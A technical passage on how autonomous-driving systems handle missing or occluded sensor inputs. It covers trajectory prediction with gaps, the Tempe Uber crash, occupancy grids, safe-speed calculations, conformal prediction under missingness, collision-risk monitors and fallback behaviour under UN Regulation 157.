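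Recurrent networks read a track one step at a time and update an internal summary at each step, so they need some input even when there was no detection. The Kalman filter, the classic tracking method, has a simple answer. It alternates between predicting the next position and correcting the prediction with a measurement, and during a gap it only predicts. Its uncertainty grows meanwhile. If a pedestrian's position is uncertain by 0.2 metres and her speed by 0.5 m/s, then after two seconds out of sight her position is uncertain by

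$$\sqrt{0.2^2+(0.5\times2)^2}\approx1.0\ \text{metre},$$

even if she never changes speed. Fujii and colleagues copy this division of labour with two recurrent networks, one for steps with a detection and one for steps without. On two sets of pedestrian recordings, this reduced the average error by 9% compared with filling in values according to the paper's abstract, and by 12% according to its introduction.

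In *MissFormer*, Becker, Hug and colleagues (2021) train a transformer that learns which steps to ignore. An observed step enters as $(x, y, 0)$ and a missing one as $(0, 0, 1)$, where the third number is the missingness indicator. The network outputs the complete track. It needs no separate method for forecasting, because it treats future steps as missing steps at the end of the track.

Early in training, the network reproduced the padded zeros as positions, and it needed a lot of data to stop. After 1,000 passes through 1,000 artificial tracks, its average error was 0.377 with gaps and 0.067 without. After 4,000 passes through 4,000 tracks, the errors were 0.081 and 0.028, so gaps still almost tripled the error. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of gaps, because a network that receives a complete and exact track only has to copy it. When Becker and colleagues added noise to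 the positions, which rules out copying, gaps raised the error by only about 30%. Their test on real pedestrians used complete histories, so it doesn't show how the network performs with real gaps.

### Looking at a track on several time scales

The multi-scale temporal fusion transformer (MTFT) of Liu and colleagues has five attention heads that relate the steps of a track at different intervals. Head 1 relates every step to every other, head 2 relates only steps that are a multiple of two apart, and so on up to head 5. If step 4 is missing, head 2 can still relate steps 3 and 5 without mixing step 4 into the result.

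By the paper's equations, the attention mask only sets this spacing. It does not exclude the missing steps, whose coordinates enter as zeros. The flags come in afterwards, when the network summarises each head's output. For each step $j$ in head $i$, it counts the observed steps that $j$ can reach, $\Delta^i_j$, and gives the step the weight

$$w^i_j=\frac{e^{\Delta^i_j}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta^i_k}}.$$

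Suppose a history has six steps, with steps 3 and 4 missing. In head 3, step 2 has a count of 2 because it reaches itself and step 5, both observed. Step 1 has a count of 1 because it reaches itself and step 4, which is missing. Steps 2 and 5 each get a weight of 29%, and the other four get 11% each. The missing steps are among those four, so the method gives them less weight but doesn't exclude them. The resulting summary of the overall motion then determines how the network combines the five heads.

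Liu and colleagues tested this on HighD, a set of German motorway recordings made by drone, from which they deleted positions at random. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in metres) five seconds ahead:

| Share of history deleted | CS-LSTM | IH-Net | Plain transformer | MTFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 30% | 3.64 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| 30–60% | 3.72 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
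| 60–90% | 3.96 | 1.45 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

The improvement of more than 39% claimed for this dataset in the paper's abstract is an average over baselines that include CS-LSTM. The improvement over a plain transformer is about 7%. The deletions also have strikingly little effect, probably because motorway traffic moves so steadily that a few scattered positions nearly determine a car's path.

In city traffic (the Argoverse dataset), a map can make up for small gaps. With up to 30% of the history missing, LAformer, which uses a lane map, was off by 3.39 metres after three seconds and MTFT by 3.62. With 60% to 90% missing, LAformer's error rose to 4.97 metres and MTFT's only to 3.86. Liu and colleagues ran LAformer and the other comparison models with their default settings. If LAformer had never been trained on tracks with gaps, part of its larger error comes from its training rather than its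 design.

### Partly missing and wholly undetected neighbours

A gap in one vehicle's track also affects the forecasts for the vehicles around it, since drivers react to each other. In *Graph-Based Spatial-Temporal Convolutional Network for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2021) represent the vehicles on a motorway as a graph in which closer vehicles influence each other more. In one test they deleted 20% of the positions in half of the sequences and filled them in by interpolation. In another they removed one vehicle's track completely.

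The average error over forecasts of one to five seconds was 1.52 metres with complete data, 1.62 with partly missing tracks and 1.77 with an undetected vehicle. One second ahead, both kinds of loss raised the error from 0.44 to 0.48 metres. Five seconds ahead, partial gaps raised it from 2.98 to 3.12 metres, and an undetected vehicle raised it to 3.53. An undetected vehicle matters more in longer forecasts, probably because other drivers need a few seconds to react to it.

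The first result understates the effect because half of the sequences were untouched. If the error in that half stayed the same, the error in the affected half was about 3.25 metres at five seconds, which is still less than 3.53. The second result presumably covers only the forecasts for the remaining vehicles, so it leaves out the main danger, which is that the car has no forecast for the undetected vehicle.

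### Random gaps and real occlusion

Random deletion produces short, scattered gaps. If each step has a 30% chance of being missing, the average gap lasts 1.4 steps, and the last five steps are all missing in only one track in 400. But a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s behind a five-metre van is out of sight for about 3.3 seconds, longer than the two-second history. Real gaps also depend on the scene. A bus at a stop hides the place where passengers tend to step into the road, and a network trained on random gaps can't learn that connection.

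Researchers delete points at random mainly because annotators of public datasets have filled in the real gaps by hand. Liu and colleagues found an exception in Argoverse, where the tracks of secondary vehicles still have their original gaps. They collected about 140,000 of these tracks, all with a sharp manoeuvre or change of speed, into a dataset called IArgoverse. The plain transformer's predictions for three seconds ahead were off by 6.02 metres and MTFT's by 5.37 metres, or 11% less. These errors are larger than in the random test with 60% to 90% of points missing, although the harder manoeuvres may explain some of the difference. They also kept only vehicles with a complete record of the following three seconds, so the dataset has no vehicle that stayed hidden or disappeared again.

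*Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026) gets closer to real losses by simulating occlusion from the geometry of the scene. Its software casts rays from the car to each road user's box, computes how much of the box is hidden, and removes fully hidden road users from the tracker's input. The gaps therefore last as long as something blocks the view. However, the tracker uses the true identity of every road user, so it never labels a reappearing pedestrian as a new one.

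*LoRFT* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses real tracking failures. A detector and tracker followed vehicles in videos from 22 motorway sites in China, and annotators continued the tracks by hand where the software lost them, producing 6,601 verified tracks. A network that used the shape of the road reconstructed the lost parts with an average error 11% lower than the best alternative's. However, the cameras stood at the roadside, and the software lost vehicles because they were far away and small, not because they were hidden.

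### Tempe: a history that the software discarded

A track can also lose its history while the sensors still detect the road user. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

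In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the car's radar detected the pedestrian roughly six seconds before the impact and its LiDAR soon afterwards, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. But the software could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. For the next five seconds, it switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". At each switch, it treated her as a new object and recalculated her trajectory from scratch, according to *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post on an engineering mailing list.

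An object with no tracked history has no measured speed, so the software assumed one. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Neither prediction put the woman in the car's path. The software identified her as a bicycle moving into that path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely (WLRN 2019, reporting the NTSB's findings).

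The tracker could have calculated the missing speed from the positions it discarded. Someone walking across the road at 1.4 m/s moves 1.4 metres in a second, far more than the error of a LiDAR measurement, so two positions a second apart would have shown that she was crossing. Changing an object's label from bicycle to pedestrian doesn't change where it was a second ago, so a tracker can keep the positions and redo only the forecast. If it has to assume a speed, it should flag the value as assumed, or the default becomes a silent imputation.

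Keeping the tracked history might not have been enough to predict the path correctly in Tempe. Streetsblog SF (2019) reports that the NTSB also found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A forecast that assumed every bicycle would follow a lane could have been wrong even with a perfect track.

### Too much reliance on history

A network can also rely on history so heavily that it repeats its own mistakes. *AutoE2E* (2026), from the Autoware Foundation's robotaxi working group, describes an open-source network that plans a car's path from camera images, a map, a route and 6.4 seconds of the car's own motion history, including its yaw rate (how fast it has been turning). In simulation the network drove five scenes without a collision, but left the road in four of them within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking over.

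The working group traced this to the yaw-rate history. In recordings of human drivers, a turning car usually keeps turning for a moment, so a network can reduce its training error by continuing the recent yaw rate. This works as long as the history comes from a competent driver, but when the network is driving, a small steering error enters the history and the network continues it. At 10 m/s, an unwanted yaw rate of 2 degrees per second moves the car 1.6 metres sideways in three seconds. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.8 metres of room on each side.

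To test this explanation, the working group replayed the recorded drives with the yaw-rate history set to zero. The planned path then stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even at moments when the car in the original simulation had already drifted 5 to 10 degrees off its lane. This is good evidence that the history caused the drift, but not that removing it would keep the car on the road. The altered plans did not steer the car, and a straight path does not necessarily bring back a car already pointing the wrong way. Zero is also a real yaw rate, that of a car driving straight, so it would be wrong in a bend.

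A possible remedy is history dropout, which works like modality dropout but hides some or all of the history in a share of the training examples, so the network has to learn to use the cameras, map and route. The working group lists dropout as a next step, along with added noise, a shorter history and a simulated drive with the yaw-rate history set to zero, but has published no results for any of them.

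History dropout also needs a flag to mark the hidden steps, or the network will treat them as measurements of a parked car. AutoE2E's history consists of 256 numbers, four measurements for each of 64 steps, which leaves no room for flags. In the paper's main benchmark, only the last four seconds are real, and the 24 earlier steps are filled with zeros. The resulting history is that of a car that stood still and then reached its full speed within one step. The paper lists this difference from the training data as a limitation.

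### Space that no sensor has measured

A road user the car has never detected has no track and so no validity flag, but the software can flag the space where someone might be. An occupancy grid divides the ground around the car into cells and marks each as free, occupied or unknown. If a laser pulse returns from a van 18 metres away, the cells along its path are marked free, the cell at 18 metres occupied and the cells behind it unknown. If a pulse doesn't return, the cells along its path stay unknown, because a missing return is not evidence of free space.

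Many grids store a probability of occupancy instead of three labels. Each measurement $z$ changes the log-odds $L$ of a cell by

$$L \leftarrow L+\log\frac{P(z\mid \text{occupied})}{P(z\mid \text{free})}.$$

A cell usually starts at $L=0$, a probability of 50%. But a cell with one measurement for an obstacle and an equally strong one against it also ends up at 50%, so the probability alone doesn't show whether the sensors have measured the cell. The grid therefore needs a separate record of which cells have been measured, which serves as a missingness mask for space. A grid with only "free" and "occupied" has to label unmeasured cells as one or the other. The car then either drives as though nobody could be behind the van or may treat the road as blocked.

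A measurement of free space also goes out of date. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can be 1.5 metres outside the hidden area one second later, so the unknown region has to grow at its edges until the sensors measure those cells again. The same grid can also represent a pedestrian whose track the tracker has deleted. If a tracker deletes any track after one second without a detection, the software loses a pedestrian who is behind a van for 3.3 seconds, unless the grid keeps a raised probability in the cells she could have reached.

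### How fast the car can go with 20 metres of visible road

The safest way to treat unknown space is to assume that it contains someone. The car must then be able to stop within the road it can see. At speed $v$, it travels $v t$ during a reaction time $t$ and another $v^2/(2a)$ while braking at $a$. Setting the sum equal to the visible distance $d$ and solving for $v$ gives

$$v=-at+\sqrt{a^2t^2+2ad}.$$

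With 20 metres of visible road, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the limit is $-3+\sqrt{9+240}\approx12.8$ m/s, or 46 km/h. Other conditions give these limits:

| Visible road | 0.5 s, 6 m/s² | 1.0 s, 6 m/s² | 0.5 s, 3 m/s² (slippery) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 38 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 60 km/h | 51 km/h |

At 50 km/h, only 4 km/h above the first limit for 20 metres, the car would still be doing about 22 km/h when it reached the obstacle. The reaction time also has to include the software's delays. If the tracker waits three extra frames at ten frames a second before it accepts a new object, the limit falls from 46 to 41 km/h.

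The formula assumes a stationary obstacle at the edge of the visible road. On a road too narrow for two cars, an oncoming driver also needs room to stop. If both cars drive and brake alike, each can use only half of the visible distance, so 20 metres allow 30 km/h.

A pedestrian behind a parked van is a harder case, because the hidden space is beside the car's path and gets closer as the car approaches. If $d$ is the distance to the van, the permitted speed falls to zero as the car reaches it, and no car could pass a row of parked vehicles. The calculation has to include the time $T$ that a pedestrian needs from coming into view until she reaches the car's path. If the front of the car gets past her crossing point within that time, it doesn't hit her. Otherwise it must be able to stop. The worst case is a car exactly $vT$ away when she appears, which gives

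$$vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le vT \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v\le 2a(T-t).$$

Suppose the gap between the van and the car's path is 1.5 metres. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s crosses it in one second, so the car can travel at up to 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. If the car moves another 0.75 metres away from the van, $T$ rises to 1.5 seconds and the permitted speed doubles to 43 km/h. The permitted speed also depends heavily on who the planner assumes is hidden. If it is a child running at 3 m/s and the gap is 1.5 metres, $T$ equals the reaction time and no speed is safe.

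### Predicting who is hidden

*Don't double it* (2026) describes how a car that always assumes the worst drives too slowly, can get stuck in dense traffic, and may create danger because other drivers can't predict what it will do. Recent methods therefore divide the hidden area into cells and train a network to estimate how likely each cell is to contain a road user and where that road user might go next.

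A network can base such estimates on the layout of the road and on the behaviour of the road users it can see. Suppose the chance of a pedestrian behind the van is 1%, and a driver in the next lane suddenly brakes. If drivers there brake 80% of the time when there is a pedestrian and 5% of the time when there isn't, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.01\times0.80}{0.01\times0.80+0.99\times0.05}\approx14\%.$$

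The braking driver can see what the car can't, so he acts as a kind of extra sensor.

If several neighbouring cells all predict the same hidden cyclist, these predictors give the planner several cyclists, each with a separate path, and it has to spend computing time on all of them. *Don't double it* aims to reduce this duplication and reports better predictions than SceneInformer, the only recent open-source method the paper's authors found for comparison.

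Scoring the predictions is also awkward because nearly all hidden cells are empty. Imagine 10,000 hidden cells of which 100 are occupied. A network that calls every cell empty is right 99.0% of the time. One that marks 150 cells as occupied, 60 of them correctly, is right only 98.7% of the time, although it is far more useful. *Don't double it* therefore uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives ($TP$, $FP$) and true and false negatives ($TN$, $FN$):

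$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The useful network scores 0.48. The formula gives 0/0 for the one that always answers "empty", which by convention counts as 0.

The training data limit how far a planner can rely on a low probability that a hidden cell is occupied. A network can only learn that such a cell was occupied if something revealed the person in it, such as a second vehicle or a drone, or if she came into view a moment later. If she stayed behind the van until the car had passed, the training data probably label her cell as empty, and the network learns that such places are safer than they are.

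## How far to trust the output when inputs are missing

If a car brakes whenever the risk of an obstacle exceeds 1%, the classifier's probabilities have to be accurate near 1%. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often obstacles occur. Among all the frames to which it gives a risk of 1%, for example, about 1% should contain an obstacle. With $\hat p$ for the predicted risk, the condition is

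$$P(y=1\mid\hat p=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p.$$

This is an average over all frames with the same prediction, and some of those frames may have inputs missing while others are complete.

### Calibrated overall, wrong in each group

In the braking example, the model trained on silently filled gaps gives 95,623 frames a risk of 0.44%, and 0.44% of them contain an obstacle, so the model is calibrated. But in 90,323 of these frames the LiDAR worked and detected nothing, and the true risk is 0.02%. In the other 5,300 the LiDAR was missing, and the true risk is 7.5%. The prediction is about 25 times too high for the first group and 17 times too low for the second.

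The expected calibration error is a common summary of such errors. To compute it, a developer sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of frames. For this model it is zero over all frames but 7.1 percentage points over the frames without LiDAR. A developer therefore has to compute it separately for each mask, which requires test recordings that include the mask even if the classifier never receives it as an input.

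Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't help if the correction receives only the prediction, because it has to turn 0.44% into the same number whether or not the LiDAR is missing. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, has this limitation because it divides the log-odds by a constant fitted on held-out data. A correction that also receives the flag can use the observed frequency for each group and return 7.5% when the LiDAR is missing.

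### Conformal prediction

Instead of a single answer, conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The usual version works with any trained model. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the developer wants ranges that contain the true distance 95% of the time:

1. Set aside 99 examples that the network has not trained on. These form the calibration set.
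2. Compute the size of the network's error on each.
3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest, say 1.8 metres.
4. On the road, report the estimated distance plus or minus 1.8 metres.

If the new frame comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. With $n$ calibration examples and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the rank to use is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

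The argument holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Ninety-nine successive frames from one drive would not be exchangeable with a frame from a new drive.

For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the model assigns to a class. The software finds a threshold on the calibration set in the same way and keeps every class whose score is at or below it. The braking classifier can then output "obstacle", "clear" or both.

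### The guarantee after imputation

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proves that the coverage guarantee still holds after imputation, whatever the reason for the missing values, provided that the imputation method treats all examples alike. The calibration examples and the new one then remain exchangeable. But the guarantee is an average over all patterns of missing inputs, and coverage can be much lower for some patterns.

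The earlier example with $y=x_1+x_2$, where the radar reading $x_1$ and the LiDAR reading $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, shows how. Now add noise with a variance of 0.06 to $y$, and suppose that the LiDAR is missing at random in 5.3% of frames. If the software fills in $0.8x_1$, the sum is the best possible prediction with or without LiDAR. The variance of the error is 0.06 when the LiDAR works and $0.36+0.06=0.42$ when it doesn't. A single margin for all frames gives these results:

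| | Share of frames | Margin needed for 95% | Shared margin | Actual coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LiDAR present | 94.7% | ±0.48 | ±0.53 | 97% |
| LiDAR missing | 5.3% | ±1.27 | ±0.53 | 59% |

The average is $0.947\times97\%+0.053\times59\%\approx95\%$, exactly as promised. Better point predictions could not fix this, since they are already the best available.

For Gaussian inputs and a linear target, Zaffran and colleagues give the length of the shortest valid interval for each mask:

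$$2q\sqrt{\beta_{\text{mis}}^\top\,\Sigma_{\text{mis}\mid\text{obs}}\,\beta_{\text{mis}}+\sigma^2}.$$

$\beta_{\text{mis}}$ holds the weights of the missing inputs, $\Sigma_{\text{mis}\mid\text{obs}}$ is the uncertainty left in them once the other inputs are known, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $q$ is 1.96 for 95% coverage. The interval grows most when a missing input has a large weight and the remaining sensors can't predict it. Losing one important sensor can therefore add more uncertainty than losing several unimportant ones.

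### Masking the calibration data to match

The remedy in the same paper is to calibrate with examples that lack the same inputs as the new case. If a frame has no LiDAR reading, the software deletes the LiDAR readings from the calibration examples, fills the gaps as usual and computes the errors again. In the example above, this gives a margin of ±1.27 for frames without LiDAR and a separate margin of ±0.48 for frames with a working LiDAR.

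The exact version of the method deletes readings from the calibration examples so that each has the same mask as the new case. If a car has lost only its LiDAR, an example in which the camera was missing can't be used, because the camera reading can't be restored. With many inputs, this can leave few usable examples. The nested version keeps them all, although some then have extra gaps. To treat the new case the same way, it predicts that case once for each calibration example, using the same extra gaps as that example. The resulting intervals tend to be too wide.

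Zaffran and colleagues prove that the exact version reaches the target for every mask if inputs go missing completely at random and the mask adds no information about the outcome once the complete inputs are known. Their proof for the nested version covers a slightly modified form of the method and also requires that uncertainty never shrinks when more inputs are missing.

In simulations with ten inputs, 20% of values missing and a target of 90%, the exact version had about 90% coverage for every mask. The coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target as more inputs went missing. The researchers also predicted platelet levels from the records of 28,855 trauma patients, which had real gaps. For each mask with more than 200 patients, their methods brought coverage closer to 90% and shortened the intervals on average.

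Masking the calibration data by deleting every LiDAR reading fails in the braking example, because a missing reading is itself evidence of an obstacle. Obstacles are present in only 2% of the calibration frames, so the answer "clear" is right in 98% of them and meets a 95% target on its own. In frames where the LiDAR really failed, "clear" is right only 92.5% of the time. Calibrating only on those frames would make the classifier output "obstacle or clear".

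*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* (Zaffran, Josse and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to classification and tests it outside its assumptions. In simulations, coverage held up when the chance of an input being missing depended on the input values, including the missing ones. It failed when the mask carried extra information about the outcome, unless the imputation was accurate enough. The paper also proves that some assumptions are necessary. If a method guarantees 95% coverage for every mask and every distribution, then for a mask that almost never occurs in the data, its prediction must include every possible outcome nearly 95% of the time.

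Later papers try to weaken these assumptions. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill the calibration data by multiple imputation, mask it to match the new case, and reweight the examples to correct for the difference between the two. They claim validity for general causes of missingness. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) disputes that generality, arguing that one of the method's basic assumptions still amounts to inputs going missing completely at random. Its own method represents incomplete examples with tree ensembles and adds the missingness indicators. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proposes two more methods based on a measure of distance between incomplete examples.

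### A threshold for each pattern

A developer can calibrate using only real sensor failures, separately for each pattern of missing inputs. This preserves anything that a missing input indicates about the outcome, but it requires far more data. Azizi (2026) points out in *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* that a finite interval with guaranteed 95% coverage needs at least 19 calibration examples per group. With exactly 19, the margin is the largest of their errors.

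According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026), a stable threshold takes about 100 examples per group. Three sensors have seven patterns with at least one sensor working, so 700 examples could be enough. In the earlier example with twelve sensors, a given pair fails together about nine times in 100,000 moments, so collecting 100 examples of that pattern would take over a million moments.

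Merging patterns of missing inputs reduces the data needed for calibration, but it can make margins too narrow for some patterns and too wide for others, as Azizi's experiments show. Azizi deleted whole inputs from datasets of rental listings, photographs and similar data. On the IMDB-WIKI dataset, margins calibrated on complete data covered only 75.8% of cases when only the tabular data remained. Calibrating with the same inputs deleted raised coverage to 95.3% but made the intervals 125% wider. A margin pooled over all the incomplete patterns covered 93.3% of these cases, still below the target. When only the text was missing, which hardly affected the predictions, the pooled margin covered 99.8% of cases and was twice as wide as necessary.

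Moayedikia compared one shared threshold with a separate threshold for each pattern of available inputs on three classification tasks. One task was to recognise digits from an image and a spoken recording, with a coverage target of 90%. The shared threshold covered 89.3% of cases with both inputs and 66.7% of cases with only one. Separate thresholds covered 89.3% and 88.9%, but their answers contained an average of 5.65 of the ten digits, compared with 1.79 for the shared threshold. On the other two tasks, the shared threshold covered too many cases when inputs were missing.

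The digit result looks like missingness shift, with a threshold suited to complete inputs applied to incomplete ones. The shared threshold's overall coverage was only 74.2%, whereas the theory would have guaranteed about 90% if the calibration and test data had contained the same mix of missing-input patterns. Because overall coverage was this low, the result probably isn't a case of a correct average hiding poor coverage in one group.

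For braking, calibrating separately for each pattern of missing sensors is not enough either, because a classifier that always outputs "clear" can meet the target and still miss every obstacle. The developer also has to calibrate frames with obstacles separately from clear ones, and most patterns will have very few frames with obstacles.

### Declining to answer

A classifier abstains when it declines to choose between the classes because each choice would be too risky. Suppose that a missed obstacle costs 100 and needless braking costs 1, as before, and that abstaining costs 0.7 on average, perhaps because the car slows down gently. If the risk of an obstacle is $p$, the expected cost of driving on is $100p$ and that of braking is $1-p$. Abstaining is the cheapest choice when

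$$0.7<100p\quad\text{and}\quad 0.7<1-p,$$

that is, for risks between 0.7% and 30%. The car then brakes after a LiDAR return (36%), drives on after a genuine "no return" (0.02%) and abstains when the LiDAR is missing (7.5%). Over the 5,300 frames without LiDAR, abstaining costs 3,710, compared with 4,900 for braking and 40,000 for driving on.

After silent imputation, the predicted risk is below the range in which the classifier abstains, so it makes a prediction in the very frames where it should abstain.

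A conformal classifier can abstain by answering "obstacle or clear", which rules nothing out, but a developer has to check how often it does this. In one of Moayedikia's tasks, classifying passages from talks as humorous or not, the method met its 90% coverage target with an average of 1.72 labels per answer out of two possible. If no answers were empty, it gave both labels in 72% of cases.

Abstention also has to cover the case where every sensor is out. Azizi's method, which adjusts margins by how much the sources disagree, is undefined when no source is left, so it requires an abstention or a fallback interval fixed in advance. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover that case. When the classifier abstains, something else in the car must still act, and the next section describes the options.

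### Confidence in a value that nobody measured

A network can be confident about an imputed reading because its confidence depends on the numbers it receives, not on where they came from. In the two-sensor example, adding $x_1$ to the LiDAR value gives the best point prediction whether that value is measured or filled in, so the missingness flag is needed only for the margin, which has to be wider when the value is filled in. Zaffran and colleagues say more generally that recovering the mask is essential for estimating an interval but less important for estimating an average.

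A network may not make good use of flags that mark missing inputs. In the 2023 simulations, the networks received these flags (the mask) as extra inputs, but the width of their prediction intervals hardly changed with the number of missing values. Without the mask, coverage for individual patterns of missing values was even worse.

Moayedikia's network uses the flag more directly. A separate output for each input source produces non-negative evidence for each class, and the software then computes an uncertainty

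$$u=\frac{K}{K+E},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $E$ the total evidence. With two classes, 18 units of evidence give $u=0.1$ and no evidence gives $u=1$. The flag sets the evidence of a missing source to zero. A silently imputed source would still produce evidence, as though it had been measured. On the digit task, the average uncertainty was 0.19 with both inputs, 0.24 with the image alone and 0.37 with speech alone. The order is right, but accuracy with speech alone was close to chance, so 0.37 is far too low.

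Disagreement between sensors has a different weakness. Azizi measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the predictions made from each source. If a car loses every source but its radar, only one prediction is left and the standard deviation is zero, the same as if all the sources agreed perfectly.

Training can also penalise a network that is more confident with fewer inputs. If $o^+$ is a set of inputs and $o^-$ is the same set with some removed, the penalty is

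$$\max\big(0,\ \text{Conf}(o^-)-\text{Conf}(o^+)\big).$$

*SimMLM* (2025) compares this with its own version, which applies the same ordering to the prediction errors during training, and reports that its version had a lower calibration error in every setting tested. Penalising confidence in this way can be wrong for individual frames, even though fewer inputs usually mean more uncertainty. For example, if the camera indicates an obstacle and the LiDAR doesn't, removing the LiDAR removes the conflict, and the network should become more confident.

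### Monitors that predict a collision

A separate network can learn to predict when the main one will fail. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, apply this idea to end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data into a planned path. Such planners usually train with a collision loss, a penalty for paths that come too close to other road users. The added network, RiskMonitor, learns to predict from the planner's internal features whether that loss will be above zero, meaning the path comes within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. A second version, RiskMonitor-G, also receives the predicted positions of other road users relative to the planned path. Neither version changes the planner.

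On nuScenes, about 8% of the paths planned by UniAD, one of four planners tested, were too close by this definition. RiskMonitor-G ranked a dangerous path above a safe one 90% of the time, and the simpler version did so 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. Two general measures of uncertainty did much worse. The spread of planned endpoints when parts of the network were randomly switched off scored 64%. The spread across five separately trained copies of the planner, which can agree on a path that leads to a collision, scored 60%.

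Xiong and colleagues then let the monitor control the brakes in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. The car braked to a standstill once the predicted risk reached a threshold. Across 20 dangerous scenarios, each run 50 times, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G and 26.5% with the simpler version. A fixed rule that checked whether the planned path overlapped the planner's own predictions lowered it to 33.3%, so the rule achieved about three quarters of RiskMonitor-G's improvement without a learned monitor. The rule barely helped in head-on scenarios, where the car collided in 81.6% of runs, compared with 55.6% for RiskMonitor-G and 43.6% for the simpler version.

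These results show that braking on a risk estimate can prevent simulated collisions, but because every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, they do not show how much harm needless braking would do in ordinary traffic. On the nuScenes recordings, a threshold that allowed one false alarm every two minutes detected only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. Allowing one every 30 seconds raised detection to between 71% and 84%. Xiong and colleagues suggest calibrating the monitor's output and braking more gently when the predicted risk is lower, and they do not claim that the monitor is ready for the road.

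None of these tests removed or degraded a sensor. The closest evidence comes from collisions with road users that the planner failed to detect, which made up 11% to 21% of the predicted collisions. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe paths, the simpler monitor flagged a smaller share of these collisions than of collisions with detected road users for all four planners. With UniAD, both versions of the monitor flagged few of the collisions with undetected road users.

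Another difficulty is that UniAD passes its later stages only the road users it is tracking. Xiong and colleagues excluded 1,369 of the 6,019 nuScenes validation frames because UniAD was tracking no vehicles in them and the monitor could not score them. A blinded camera could also leave UniAD tracking no vehicles on a busy road, and the monitor would again be unable to score the frame.

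## What the vehicle does when an input is missing

When a classifier abstains because its LiDAR has failed, something still has to control the moving car. The responses range from carrying on with the remaining sensors to stopping on the road. The more drastic responses protect better against whatever the car can't detect, but they create new dangers, mostly for the traffic behind.

### Carrying on with the remaining sensors

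Carrying on makes sense if the other sensors can supply the missing information, or if the car doesn't need it at the moment. CMT, for example, lost little accuracy on average without one of its six cameras. Every car has to carry on for the first moments of a failure, because the other responses take time.

How much a missing sensor matters depends on the manoeuvre. A car that stays in its lane hardly needs its rear sensors, but it can't change lanes safely without them. *UN Regulation No. 157* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while the driver may do other things. It allows a lane change only if no failure limits the system's ability to perform it safely.

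The regulation also treats the road beyond the rear sensors' range as occupied. If the car detects nobody in the other lane, it has to assume that a vehicle is just out of range and approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit, or at 160 km/h if that is lower. In an ordinary lane change, that vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, and the gap must never be shorter than the distance the car covers in one second. For a car at 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130, the rear sensors therefore need a range of

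$$16.7\times0.4+\frac{16.7^2}{2\times3}+27.8\approx81\ \text{m},$$

where 16.7 m/s is the closing speed and 27.8 metres is what the car covers in a second. If dirt cuts the range to 50 metres, the car has to stay in its lane at that speed. This protects other drivers only if the software notices that the range has shrunk.

Continuing to drive is dangerous because the car no longer has a backup. If the LiDAR has failed and the radar was its backup, nothing can take over if the radar fails too. The radar is very unlikely to fail in the next ten seconds, but it is about 3,600 times more likely to fail over ten hours of driving, so a designer should limit how long the car may continue in this state.

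### Slowing down

Slowing down suits a loss that shortens the distance at which the car can detect things, such as fog or a dirty LiDAR window. Regulation 157 ties a system's top speed to its forward detection range:

| Top speed | Minimum forward range |
|---:|---:|
| 60 km/h | 46 m |
| 90 km/h | 75 m |
| 110 km/h | 110 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m |

These values assume braking at 5 m/s². The manufacturer declares the range for good conditions, but the system has to slow down when the actual range is shorter. If fog halves the range from 150 to 75 metres, the table suggests a limit of 90 km/h. Braking from that speed takes 62.5 metres, which leaves 12.5 metres, or half a second, for the system to react. The earlier speed limits for hidden pedestrians rest on similar reasoning.

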